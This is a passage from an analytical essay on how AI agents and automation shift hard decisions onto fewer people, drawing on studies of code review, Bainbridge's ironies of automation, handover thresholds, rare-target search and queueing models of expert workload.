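| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviewers grew by half, and the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

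We can't tell whether each human reviewer faced more hard decisions. By the break-even formula in the first section, with 3.1 times the volume and 1.5 times the staff, the load per reviewer stays level only if the AI reviewers settle 1 − 1.5/3.1, or 52%, of the hard cases. They looked at about 84% of all changes by the end, but He and colleagues didn't record which changes were hard or how many of those the AI reviewers settled correctly. Silent approvals are also ambiguous, because they may come from careful readers who found nothing wrong or from people who barely looked.

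The quality figures are mildly reassuring. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these figures can miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and people can only revert mistakes they notice. However, Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA team linked greater use of AI to more "software delivery instability", meaning more releases that developers had to withdraw or patch. This disagreement matters for the burden of decisions as well as for quality, because a bad release can force someone to make an urgent decision.

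He and colleagues consider their company close to a best case for AI because it paid for the tools without a cap, encouraged experiments and had many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only 12% in those created before 2022, and the 12% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A bank with thirty-year-old software should therefore not expect its output to double.

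### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Current non-users would have been a less reliable comparison because some were probably using AI privately.

The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

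Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra human work. For a hypothetical single stage where both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the formula is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

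where A is the code arriving from AI and H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it. If A doubles and H stays at 1, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. After that, only more human effort, or AI that can take over some of it, makes a difference.

Mistakes usually reach customers through a release, so the number of decisions about whether to ship has probably risen by closer to 30% than 180%. But on these averages, each release now contains about twice as many commits as before, so whoever approves it has more to understand.

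The study also provides evidence about a premise of the stretching argument, that there is demand for the extra work. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers have used their new capacity to release more apps since mid-2025, with sharp growth in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. Some of these apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude most of the software that companies buy or build for internal use, where a manager may have asked for every feature.

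### Longer days or fuller ones

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. They observed work there two days a week, followed internal messages and carried out more than 40 interviews. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, their 2026 Harvard Business Review article, reports that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into lunches and evenings. The company had not told anyone to use AI. One engineer had expected to work less but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

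Some of the extra work went to colleagues. Product managers and designers began writing code with AI, and engineers then had to correct it, finish it and coach them. Designers no longer had to ask an engineer to build something, but an engineer still had to judge whether the result was fit to use, often in informal chats that would not appear in any record of workload.

Ranganathan and Ye saw things a survey would miss, such as the "quick last prompt" people sent before leaving their desks. But they had no comparison company and reported no count of hours, and technology companies get busier for many reasons.

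Activity logs give some evidence that time saved by AI is turned into more work. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking engineers' work. With AI, the developers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside normal hours. The rise in commits is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who produce more at every hour will also produce more at night. The share of activity outside normal hours is a better measure. At the company He and colleagues studied, it rose from 7% to 11%, and developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1. But the extra days explain at most a fifth of the AI-related gain in output.

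Studies of whole labour markets disagree about hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used one-day time diaries from about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector, covering 2004 to 2023. It ranked occupations by how closely their tasks resembled the content of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, weekly hours rose by 3.75 more for workers in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking than for those at the 25th.

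That is a surprisingly large effect for the first year of a chatbot. According to survey data on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, AI saved American workers 1.6% of all work hours in the third quarter of 2024, or 38 minutes of a 40-hour week. Exposed occupations presumably used AI more than the average, but it is hard to see how it could have added several hours to their week a year earlier. Exposure is also not the same as use, so anything else that happened to those occupations in 2023 could be part of the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from other American data. It found that exposed workers did work longer hours before language models arrived, but that this link then weakened markedly.

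The Danish evidence is stronger because it identifies who used the tools. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The study compared users of AI chatbots with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effects on hours and earnings were both close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects above 2%, which for hours is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The study also found no effect among daily users.

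In the same survey, 85% of users said they put the saved time into other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task where they had saved it, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. (They could give more than one answer.) If they are right, they fit more work into a day of the same length. This fits the law of stretched systems well, although the records stop in December 2024 and mostly describe people using chatbots, not agents that work alone for hours.

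In South Korea, by contrast, workers took most of the time AI saved them as leisure while at work (Suh and Oh, 2026, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*). Suh and Oh estimated from a representative survey that AI cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. Suh and Oh point to output quotas, which are often fixed or slow to change, so an employee who meets the quota early has no reason to volunteer for a higher one. Official records of hours would not show this leisure, because the employee is still at the office.

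Both surveys rely on what people say about their own time, and workers may be reluctant to tell a government survey that AI has given them longer breaks. A randomised trial does show that AI can free time. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave an AI tool to half of 6,000 office workers for six months, and those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email. Activities that colleagues had to change together stayed much the same. An employee can answer email faster but can't shorten the weekly meeting alone, so AI neither reduces nor adds to the work in that part of the day.

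### Are there more hard decisions?

None of these studies counts the hard decisions that people faced before and after AI arrived. A few measure something nearby.

The most direct question appears in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey in which developers compared programming with and without AI on 26 items. They reported that with AI they switched between tasks more, reached deep focus less often, felt less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in how often they solved hard problems independently or in rushing to meet deadlines. Both items only just passed the statistical test for "practically no change", with p-values of about 0.05. A hard problem, such as an obscure bug, also doesn't necessarily involve a hard decision.

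The developers also said that they reviewed fewer pull requests when working with AI, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled load per reviewer. AI reviewers may have taken over some of that work, or people outside the survey may do most of the reviewing.

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, asked 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies about strain from AI (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, 2026). They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity, and link it to intensive oversight and to the workload that AI adds. Of the AI users, 14% said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Those affected reported 33% more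 decision fatigue than other workers (Allwork.Space, *Heavy AI Use Is Causing "Brain Fry" Among Workers*, 2026).

People can get decision fatigue from approving two hundred trivial outputs, so it isn't a reliable measure of how hard their decisions are. The differences between occupations suggest something like this is happening. ITPro gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and around 9% among managers and leaders. If hard decisions were the main cause, we would expect managers to be near the top. Perhaps they oversee fewer agents, but then the cause would be the oversight, not the difficulty of the choices. The survey took place only once, in January 2026, so we can't tell from it whether AI tired people out or people with exhausting jobs were more likely to use several agents.

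The clearest case of new hard decisions comes from Danish schools. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe tasks that they had only because of chatbots. Where employers had taken some initiative on AI, about 17% of users had such tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere, and 35% of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output for quality or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers named "detecting AI-generated homework". A teacher who suspects a pupil of cheating usually can't be certain, and a false accusation does real harm, so this is a hard decision, and one that teachers rarely faced before 2022. Pupils who save time with AI also create decisions for teachers who don't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, most of it monitoring and responding to what their students did with it.

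### Orders, choice or a learning period

He and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the obvious explanation, the company's order to double output, was enough by itself to cause the increase. Once they accounted for AI use, output rose by only about 10% after the order, and developers who never adopted AI faced the same target. But the order prompted many people to start using AI tools, so some of AI's effect is indirectly an effect of the order. Much of the increase also came for everyone at once in the months before the June 2026 deadline. Better models, AI reviewers or the deadline itself could have caused that late surge.

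Workers can also feel pressure to do more without being ordered to. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, told Scientific American that engineers it interviewed felt they had to get more done, and that this seemed to be adding to their hours. Jiang and colleagues found in the American diaries that hours grew more where a few employers dominated local hiring and workers could not easily leave. During the pandemic, hours also grew more in jobs that people could do from home and that employers could monitor with AI. The Korean results are also consistent with employer pressure lengthening hours, because a fixed quota prevents the employer from claiming the saved time.

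The Berkeley study is the best evidence that workers themselves turn the time AI saves into more work. In Rasmussen's model, staff push away from overwork, but at this company they moved towards it voluntarily because AI made new tasks feel possible and often enjoyable. The extra work may not stay voluntary for long. Ye told Laura Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that expectations can gradually reset until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". The first designer to write her own code is experimenting, but once most of her colleagues do it too, a designer who would rather not has to explain why.

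The more hopeful explanation is that the extra work is part of a learning period. New technologies often take extra effort before they save any, and 26% of the new AI-related tasks in Denmark consisted of fitting chatbots into existing work, such as writing a policy on their use. Much of that work should end once the policy exists, but checking AI output will continue for as long as the output needs checking.

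In the Boston Consulting Group survey, the people most at risk of the strain were early adopters and enthusiasts, many of whom their companies saw as high performers. This suggests that inexperience isn't the main cause. But these people also oversaw the most AI, so experience may have helped them, but not enough.

In 2025, as the volume of changes at He and colleagues' company outgrew what reviewers could handle, the slowest tenth of pull requests came to take 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. Delays shrank again in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through careful review, not because it had learned to review carefully any faster. For changes on which a person wrote comments, the cutoff for the slowest tenth was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

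## Why the cases left to people are harder

When an agent takes the routine work first, people see a different mix of cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same change in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automation can make the difficult parts of an operator's job harder "by taking away the easy parts".

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers who saw operators as unreliable tried to eliminate the role by automating every task they could specify. This left operators with the tasks that engineers could not work out how to automate. These were an arbitrary mix, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

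People are bad at monitoring a display on which little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also had no good basis for judging a computer's decisions if managers had installed it because it made better decisions than a person.

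Taking over is hard for other reasons. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who has only watched for months overshoots and makes it swing around the target. The operator also has to act when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and without knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

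Some of this applies only to plants like those she studied. A chemical process keeps running while the operator thinks, but an insurance claim waits, so the person who picks it up can read the file from the beginning and doesn't need precise timing. The designers of those plants also knew which tasks they had left to people. But nobody writes out the rules a language model uses to settle a claim, and the claims it gets wrong change with every new model.

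The trouble with monitoring carries over to offices. Early experiments on attention used brief signals, which a person could miss by looking away. In airport security and breast screening, the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), but readers still miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first tested this with an artificial baggage search. When they cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7% (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect (reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). An employee who checks a thousand agent-written letters to find the three bad ones faces a similar search.

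### The substitution myth

Researchers who study how people work with machines call the mistaken belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged the "substitution myth". Engineers once divided tasks using lists of what people and machines each do best. Bainbridge reported that several writers already found this method inadequate in the early 1980s because it ignored how people and machines would work together.

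A clerk who types in insurance claims may also notice that four of them describe the same dented car, or that customers keep misreading question 7. Noticing these things isn't part of the task, so an agent may do the typing perfectly while the insurer loses the clerk's observations. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that few procedures or automated systems would function without the variation in how people work, which managers tend to treat as a liability.

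The machine also adds work, because someone has to set it up, monitor it and decide when to believe it. Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

The belief that an agent can take over one task without changing the rest of an office's work is sometimes roughly true, as with an agent that converts dates from one format to another.

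### Which cases an agent should hand over

Suppose an agent has a probability p of deciding a case wrongly, a mistake costs C, and a person's attention to the case costs A. Leaving the case with the agent costs p × C on average. If a person would always get it right, the agent should hand the case over when

p × C > A

People make mistakes too. If the person would be wrong with probability q, the condition becomes

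(p − q) × C > A

so a case is not worth handing over, however hard it is, if the person would do no better than the agent.

Suppose a person's attention costs $10 a case and the person makes no mistakes. If an error on a refund costs $50, the agent should hand the case to a person only when its own chance of error exceeds 20%. For an insurance claim where a wrong refusal costs the customer $20,000, the threshold is 0.05%. Under this rule, people get the cases with high uncertainty, high stakes or both. Hard decisions have both, so a well-designed agent deliberately concentrates them on people.

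The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is good, and an agent can be confident but wrong. The organisation also has to count all of C. An insurer that counts its own losses from a wrong refusal but not the customer's will set up its agent to hand over too few claims.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are hard. The agent recognises most of the hard ones and hands 80% of them to people, along with 5% of the easy ones.

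| | All cases | Handed to a person | Settled by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Easy | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

Of the cases that reach people, 64% are now hard, against 10% before. In general, if h is the share of all cases that is hard, and the agent hands over a share r of the hard cases and a share f of the easy ones,

hard share of the remaining cases = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

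The caseload has fallen by 87.5%, but hard decisions have fallen by only 20%, so a manager who estimates the work from the caseload alone will badly underestimate it. If, as in the office in the first section, a hard case takes 20 minutes and an easy one takes 3, the average case used to take 4.7 minutes and now takes 13.9. Staffing the 125 remaining cases at the old average would provide about a third of the time they need.

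If the agent then improves on easy cases and hands over only 1% of them, people get 89 cases, 90% of which are hard. Their work looks harder still because selection has raised the average difficulty, but no single case is harder. They have the same 80 hard decisions as before and fewer interruptions.

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal scans. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) considers using AI to rule out the lowest-risk scans, which would leave radiologists with fewer scans to read and a higher proportion of cancers among them.

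The 20 hard cases that the agent settled without telling anyone are a separate problem. The agent may have decided most of them well, but they are among 875 settled cases, so an auditor who reads 100 of those at random will see two or three of the hard ones on average. Wolfe's results suggest that the auditor could easily overlook one.

### Trouble that grows during an incident

Many of the cases an agent hands over will be incidents that are still developing, such as a failing server or a patient who is getting worse. Woods and Patterson (2000) found in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* that such incidents require both more thinking and more coordination with others as the trouble spreads.

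The main example is a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a flight controller noticed that one of the auxiliary power units was losing hydraulic fluid. The controllers immediately recognised this as a leak and had to decide whether to abort. They quickly calculated that the leak was below the limit for an abort, so the flight continued. They then had to inform the flight director and plan a response before the shuttle reached orbit. They wanted both to protect the damaged system and to find out what was wrong with it, but these goals conflicted. They decided to change the order in which the crew would shut down the power units so that they could learn more about the fault.

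The work kept spreading after that. Controllers of other systems needed to know whether the leak affected them, and the engineers who had designed the power units wanted more information. There was a series of meetings about what the leak meant for the planned docking with the Mir space station and for the return to Earth. Mission control called in more specialists, who helped with the work but also had to coordinate with everyone else.

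A tool can save time on average and still make an incident harder to handle. Woods and Patterson use Earl Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for machines that help most when people are least busy and add the most work when they are busiest. An agent might save an engineer two hours on a quiet day, but she might then spend ten of the first fifteen minutes of an outage working out what it has already changed.

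Older diagnostic programs had this fault. They worked on a problem alone and presented a conclusion with an explanation, by which time the operators were busy with several other tasks. The operators had to check the conclusion against the rest of their data while watching for new events, and in practice they ignored the programs. An AI agent that investigates an outage for forty minutes and then hands an engineer a long summary has the same fault, even if the summary is excellent. Keeping the engineer informed during the investigation would help more, but it would take up some of the attention the agent was meant to save.

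Woods and Patterson base their principle on real and simulated incidents, but don't measure how fast demands grow or how often the pattern fails to appear. The principle also doesn't apply to everything an agent hands over, since some cases, such as a disputed invoice, don't get harder over a few days.

The re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues (2025), which Woods summarises in his slides, shows how automation can add to an escalating problem. Besides the overruled crews and hidden faults mentioned earlier, it found:

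- One automated system can compensate for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft reaches an unusual state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. This is the hidden fault that Bainbridge had warned about.
- Systems meant to catch failures can miss them and delay the diagnosis, or raise false alerts that lead crews to do the wrong thing.
- Crews can be unsure which person or system controls which function at a given moment, and may not notice when this changes.
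- Control can pass to the crew in "bumpy, large, and late" transfers, sometimes in a busy phase of flight when there is less time than expected to work out what is wrong.

These findings show what can happen but not how often, because the slides don't give the number of incidents involving each problem. Rayo and colleagues also found that crews were central to resolving the problems, by switching systems off or reconfiguring them. A crew can do that only if it understands the systems well enough to know which one to switch off.

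### Loss of practice and context

When an agent does most of the work, people lose most of their practice at it. Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand were better at detecting its failures than people who monitored an automatic controller. Strauch describes this result in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, and considers the problems she raised still unresolved.

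Pilots who rely on automation can lose the manual flying skills they need in a malfunction. At an event covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to deal with malfunctions by flying manually, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

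Judgement needs practice as much as manual control does. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She also reported a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Friedrichsen's blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this to AI agents. The people who now supervise agents learned the work by doing it, so any loss of skill will show only after some years, and their successors may never have learned it. This is a prediction, and the loss would matter less if agents improved faster than people forgot.

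People also learn what a normal case looks like by handling easy ones. A loan officer who sees only the applications an agent flagged as suspicious may forget how many honest people have irregular incomes.

Context is easier to restore than skill. According to Woods and Patterson, the shuttle programme's on-call staff spent time learning about the current mission before anything went wrong, so that they would already know the background if they had to join an incident. In office work, the organisation could send its staff a random sample of ordinary cases along with the ones the agent hands over. In the example above, reviewing 50 such cases a day at 3 minutes each would take two and a half hours of staff time. People would stay in practice, and each day the sample would include about one of the 20 hard cases that the agent settled without flagging them. Few managers who have just bought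 an agent to save time will want to spend staff time this way.

### The case that people's work gets easier

All of this assumes that hard cases stay with people. The most direct objection is that more capable agents settle more of them, and agents are quickly getting better at work that requires judgement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent wrote all the code, so that the model's programming ability would not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and limits on computing time, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

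The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Efficiency among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing time used, has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

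Choosing an experiment takes judgement under uncertainty, but a bad choice wastes computer time and harms nobody. The tasks were also unusually easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

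People are still ahead on a different kind of research judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%. But the researchers could be wrong about which proposal would work out. TasteVal compares choices with actual results, so it is the better test of judgement where results arrive quickly.

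Some hard decisions can't have a test of that kind, because the hard part is working out what people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that written requirements for software never fully capture this. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one. "Prioritise VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the network team and another to the billing team. A demand for speed may conflict with a demand to encrypt everything, and someone with authority has to choose between them. A more capable agent could notice such a conflict sooner and often guess the answer from past choices. But the paper points out that two ways of predicting people's judgement can fit every past choice and still disagree about a new case. It expects human judgement to become one of the main bottlenecks in software as code becomes cheap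 to produce.

Even when a person must decide, an agent can make the decision easier. It can gather the documents and set out the options, as in the first section's office. It can also give the person time to think, for example by keeping a failing service running for another hour while an engineer decides what to do. Bainbridge cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think about other things. She ended her paper by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

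Having the agent prepare a case for a person also has a drawback, because the agent chooses what the person sees. Bainbridge suspected that people learn less from information presented so well that they don't have to think about it. A person may also accept a well-argued draft without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

Wolfe's work on rare targets gives another reason for optimism. If people miss more targets when targets are rare, they should miss fewer once an agent has removed most of the harmless cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans contain a target. At Wolfe's rates, a person who reads them all misses 30% of the targets and finds 7. If an agent first narrows the scans to 16, 8 of which contain a target, the person misses only 7% of those 8 and finds about 7.4. That is slightly more, even though the agent discarded two targets, and the person reads 16 scans instead of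 1,000. The agent and the person together find more targets than the person alone as long as the agent passes on more than 0.70 / 0.93, or about 75%, of them.

This calculation applies laboratory rates to real work, where they may not hold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, and that the only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. This method also produced more false alarms, which matters less when only eight harmless scans are left to misjudge. The need for feedback is a practical obstacle, because a radiologist may wait years to learn whether a scan she cleared contained a cancer.

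A richer mix might also hold people's attention better. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

The benefit applies only to the cases the agent hands over. In the same example, the 984 scans the agent kept contain two targets, or 0.2%, so anyone who checks those scans has a harder search than the original one.

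### Can agents improve faster than operations grow?

If the agent hands a share r of the hard cases to people, the first section's formula for the total burden becomes V × h × r. If the volume V doubles and the hard share h stays the same, r must halve to keep the burden level. Volume grew 3.1-fold at the company that He and colleagues studied, so if the hard share had stayed the same, AI reviewers would have had to settle 68% of the hard changes to keep the total burden on people level.

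Progress like that in TasteVal could plausibly outpace such growth for a while. But nobody knows how to convert a doubling in efficiency at choosing experiments into a change in r for insurance claims or hospital beds. No published study seems to have tracked r and V together in one workplace. The hard share could also change, depending on whether the new work is ambitious or routine.

In the long run, the burden on people depends on whether r, the share of hard decisions the agent hands over to them, can fall to zero. Suppose people insist on making 5% of the hard decisions themselves, because the law requires it or because only they can say what they want. An agent that starts by handing over 80% can improve until it hands over 5%, which offsets a sixteenfold increase in the number of hard decisions. After that, the burden on people doubles whenever the number of hard decisions doubles,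 however capable the agent becomes.

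## What happens when fewer people decide

Organisations kept small groups of people for difficult cases long before AI agents existed. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and his colleagues: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." An agent that settles most cases and hands over the rest fits easily into this arrangement, and economists have a theory of why organisations choose it.

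### Workers, experts and exceptions

Most clerks at an insurer would rarely use training in how to handle a disputed fire claim. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) shows why it is cheaper to teach workers the common, easy problems and have them pass the rest to specialists. The argument depends on it being costly to match a problem to someone who can solve it, so the clerk tries first and asks for help after failing.

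Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, who quote Sloan's remark, add AI to this model. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that the person can solve. A worker spends one unit of time on each case. If the worker gets stuck, an expert spends h units helping, whether or not the expert turns out to know the answer. One expert can therefore support

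team size = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose help takes half as long as a case. If workers solve 80% of their cases, an expert can support 10 of them, and if they solve 90%, the expert can support 20.

In both teams, the expert answers two requests in the time a worker spends on one case. With better workers, the team grows but the expert stays just as busy, because firms in the model always fill the expert's time. The same thing happened in the hypothetical 1,000-case office when its manager set staffing by minutes of work.

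The effect of AI agents depends on how much they know. If they know about as much as the human workers did, they do routine work cheaply but need experts to help them, so the most knowledgeable workers become experts. More people then spend their time on hard problems, and the total burden rises. The best experts move to supervising AI, and some end up with smaller teams because their former human workers knew more than the AI does and asked for help less often.

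If AI agents know as much as some of the experts, the least knowledgeable experts go back to routine work. The remaining experts support larger teams, which ask them only about the hardest problems. This fits the relocation argument better, although the model predicts that humans will spend fewer total hours solving problems.

Both predictions assume there is always more work to do, so the model can't be used to test whether organisations fill their new capacity. Ide and Talamàs also consider what happens if computing power becomes so abundant that the work runs out. In that case, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it can't solve.

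An AI that only gives advice has a different effect. The least knowledgeable workers ask it for help and no longer need a human expert. Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which AI helped novices most were about this kind of AI, so those studies' results may not apply to agents that do the work themselves.

The model also ranks everyone on one scale, so an expert can solve everything that a less knowledgeable AI can. Real agents are more uneven. In a follow-up, *The Turing Valley* (2024), people and machines know different things and can't be ranked on one scale, so together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. A case that an agent hands over might be easy for a person, or the person might still need the agent's help.

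### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a very similar formula to estimate how many robots one operator can look after:

agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1

If an agent runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, one person can supervise 27/3 + 1 = 10 agents. Each agent's cycle lasts 30 minutes, which is exactly enough time for ten 3-minute interventions. The formula adds 1 because an agent stops working while the person helps it.

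If the interventions are harder and take 6 minutes instead of 3, one person can supervise only 5.5 agents. A manager who had planned for 3-minute interventions would have given each person almost twice that many. A better agent may not reduce the person's workload. If it runs for 54 minutes between interventions, but the ones it still needs take 6 minutes, each person can again supervise 10 agents. The person makes 10 interventions an hour instead of 20, but each takes twice as long, so the person is busy the whole time in both cases.

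The time an intervention takes should include the time a person needs to work out what the agent was doing. If that takes two minutes and the decision takes one, a manager who counts only the decision will calculate that a person can supervise 28 agents instead of 10.

Even the correct answer is an upper limit, because it assumes that agents never need help at the same time. Suppose the running times and interventions vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 27 and 3 minutes. A person with 10 agents is then busy only 83% of the time, but an agent that needs help waits six minutes on average, because sometimes several agents need help at once and at other times none do.

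### Waiting for an expert

Queues become much longer when work keeps arriving regardless of how many cases are already waiting. In the simplest model, one person handles cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If u is the person's utilisation, the average wait before the person starts on a case is

average wait = u / (1 − u)

measured in average case lengths. At 80% utilisation the wait is 4 case lengths, and at 95% it is 19. If a case takes 20 minutes, that is the difference between waiting 80 minutes and waiting more than six hours. The wait grows so fast because nobody can save an idle quarter of an hour in the morning for a rush in the afternoon. The experts in Ide and Talamàs's model are busy all the time, which works only because the model has no random arrivals. With them, the queue would grow forever.

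Some cases, such as a failing server, also get harder while they wait. Suppose an expert is busy 90% of the time and delays make each case take a tenth longer. The expert is then busy 99% of the time, and the average wait rises from 9 times the length of a case to 99 times, which makes the cases harder still.

This seems to be a strong argument against giving all the hard cases to a few people, but doing so can also shorten waits if those people share one queue. When ten departments have one expert each, cases will often wait in one department while the expert in another has nothing to do. If the ten experts work as a pool, a case waits only when all of them are busy. The table gives the average wait, measured in case lengths, under the same assumptions as before.

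| Utilisation | One expert | Three experts sharing a queue | Ten experts sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

Ten experts who share one queue and are busy 95% of the time make people wait less than half as long as experts who have separate queues and are busy 80% of the time.

Pooled experts have to handle one another's cases, and an expert from another department may need longer to understand the background. Suppose this makes every case take 19% longer, which raises the pool's utilisation from 80% to 95%. The average wait is then about twice the original time per case, or half the wait with separate experts. Pooling therefore still shortens waits despite a fairly large loss of local knowledge. This benefit is more likely to be lost if a manager sees the short queue and decides to reduce the number of experts.

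### When every agent needs help at once

A company can reasonably base staffing on averages if its agents need help at unrelated times. Suppose it runs 100 agents, and each has a 10% chance of needing a person in any half-hour. On average 10 will need one, with a standard deviation of 3. If the company has enough staff for 16 requests, two standard deviations above the average, the staff can keep up in about 98% of half-hours.

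Now suppose that the agents tend to get stuck together. For n agents that each need help with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

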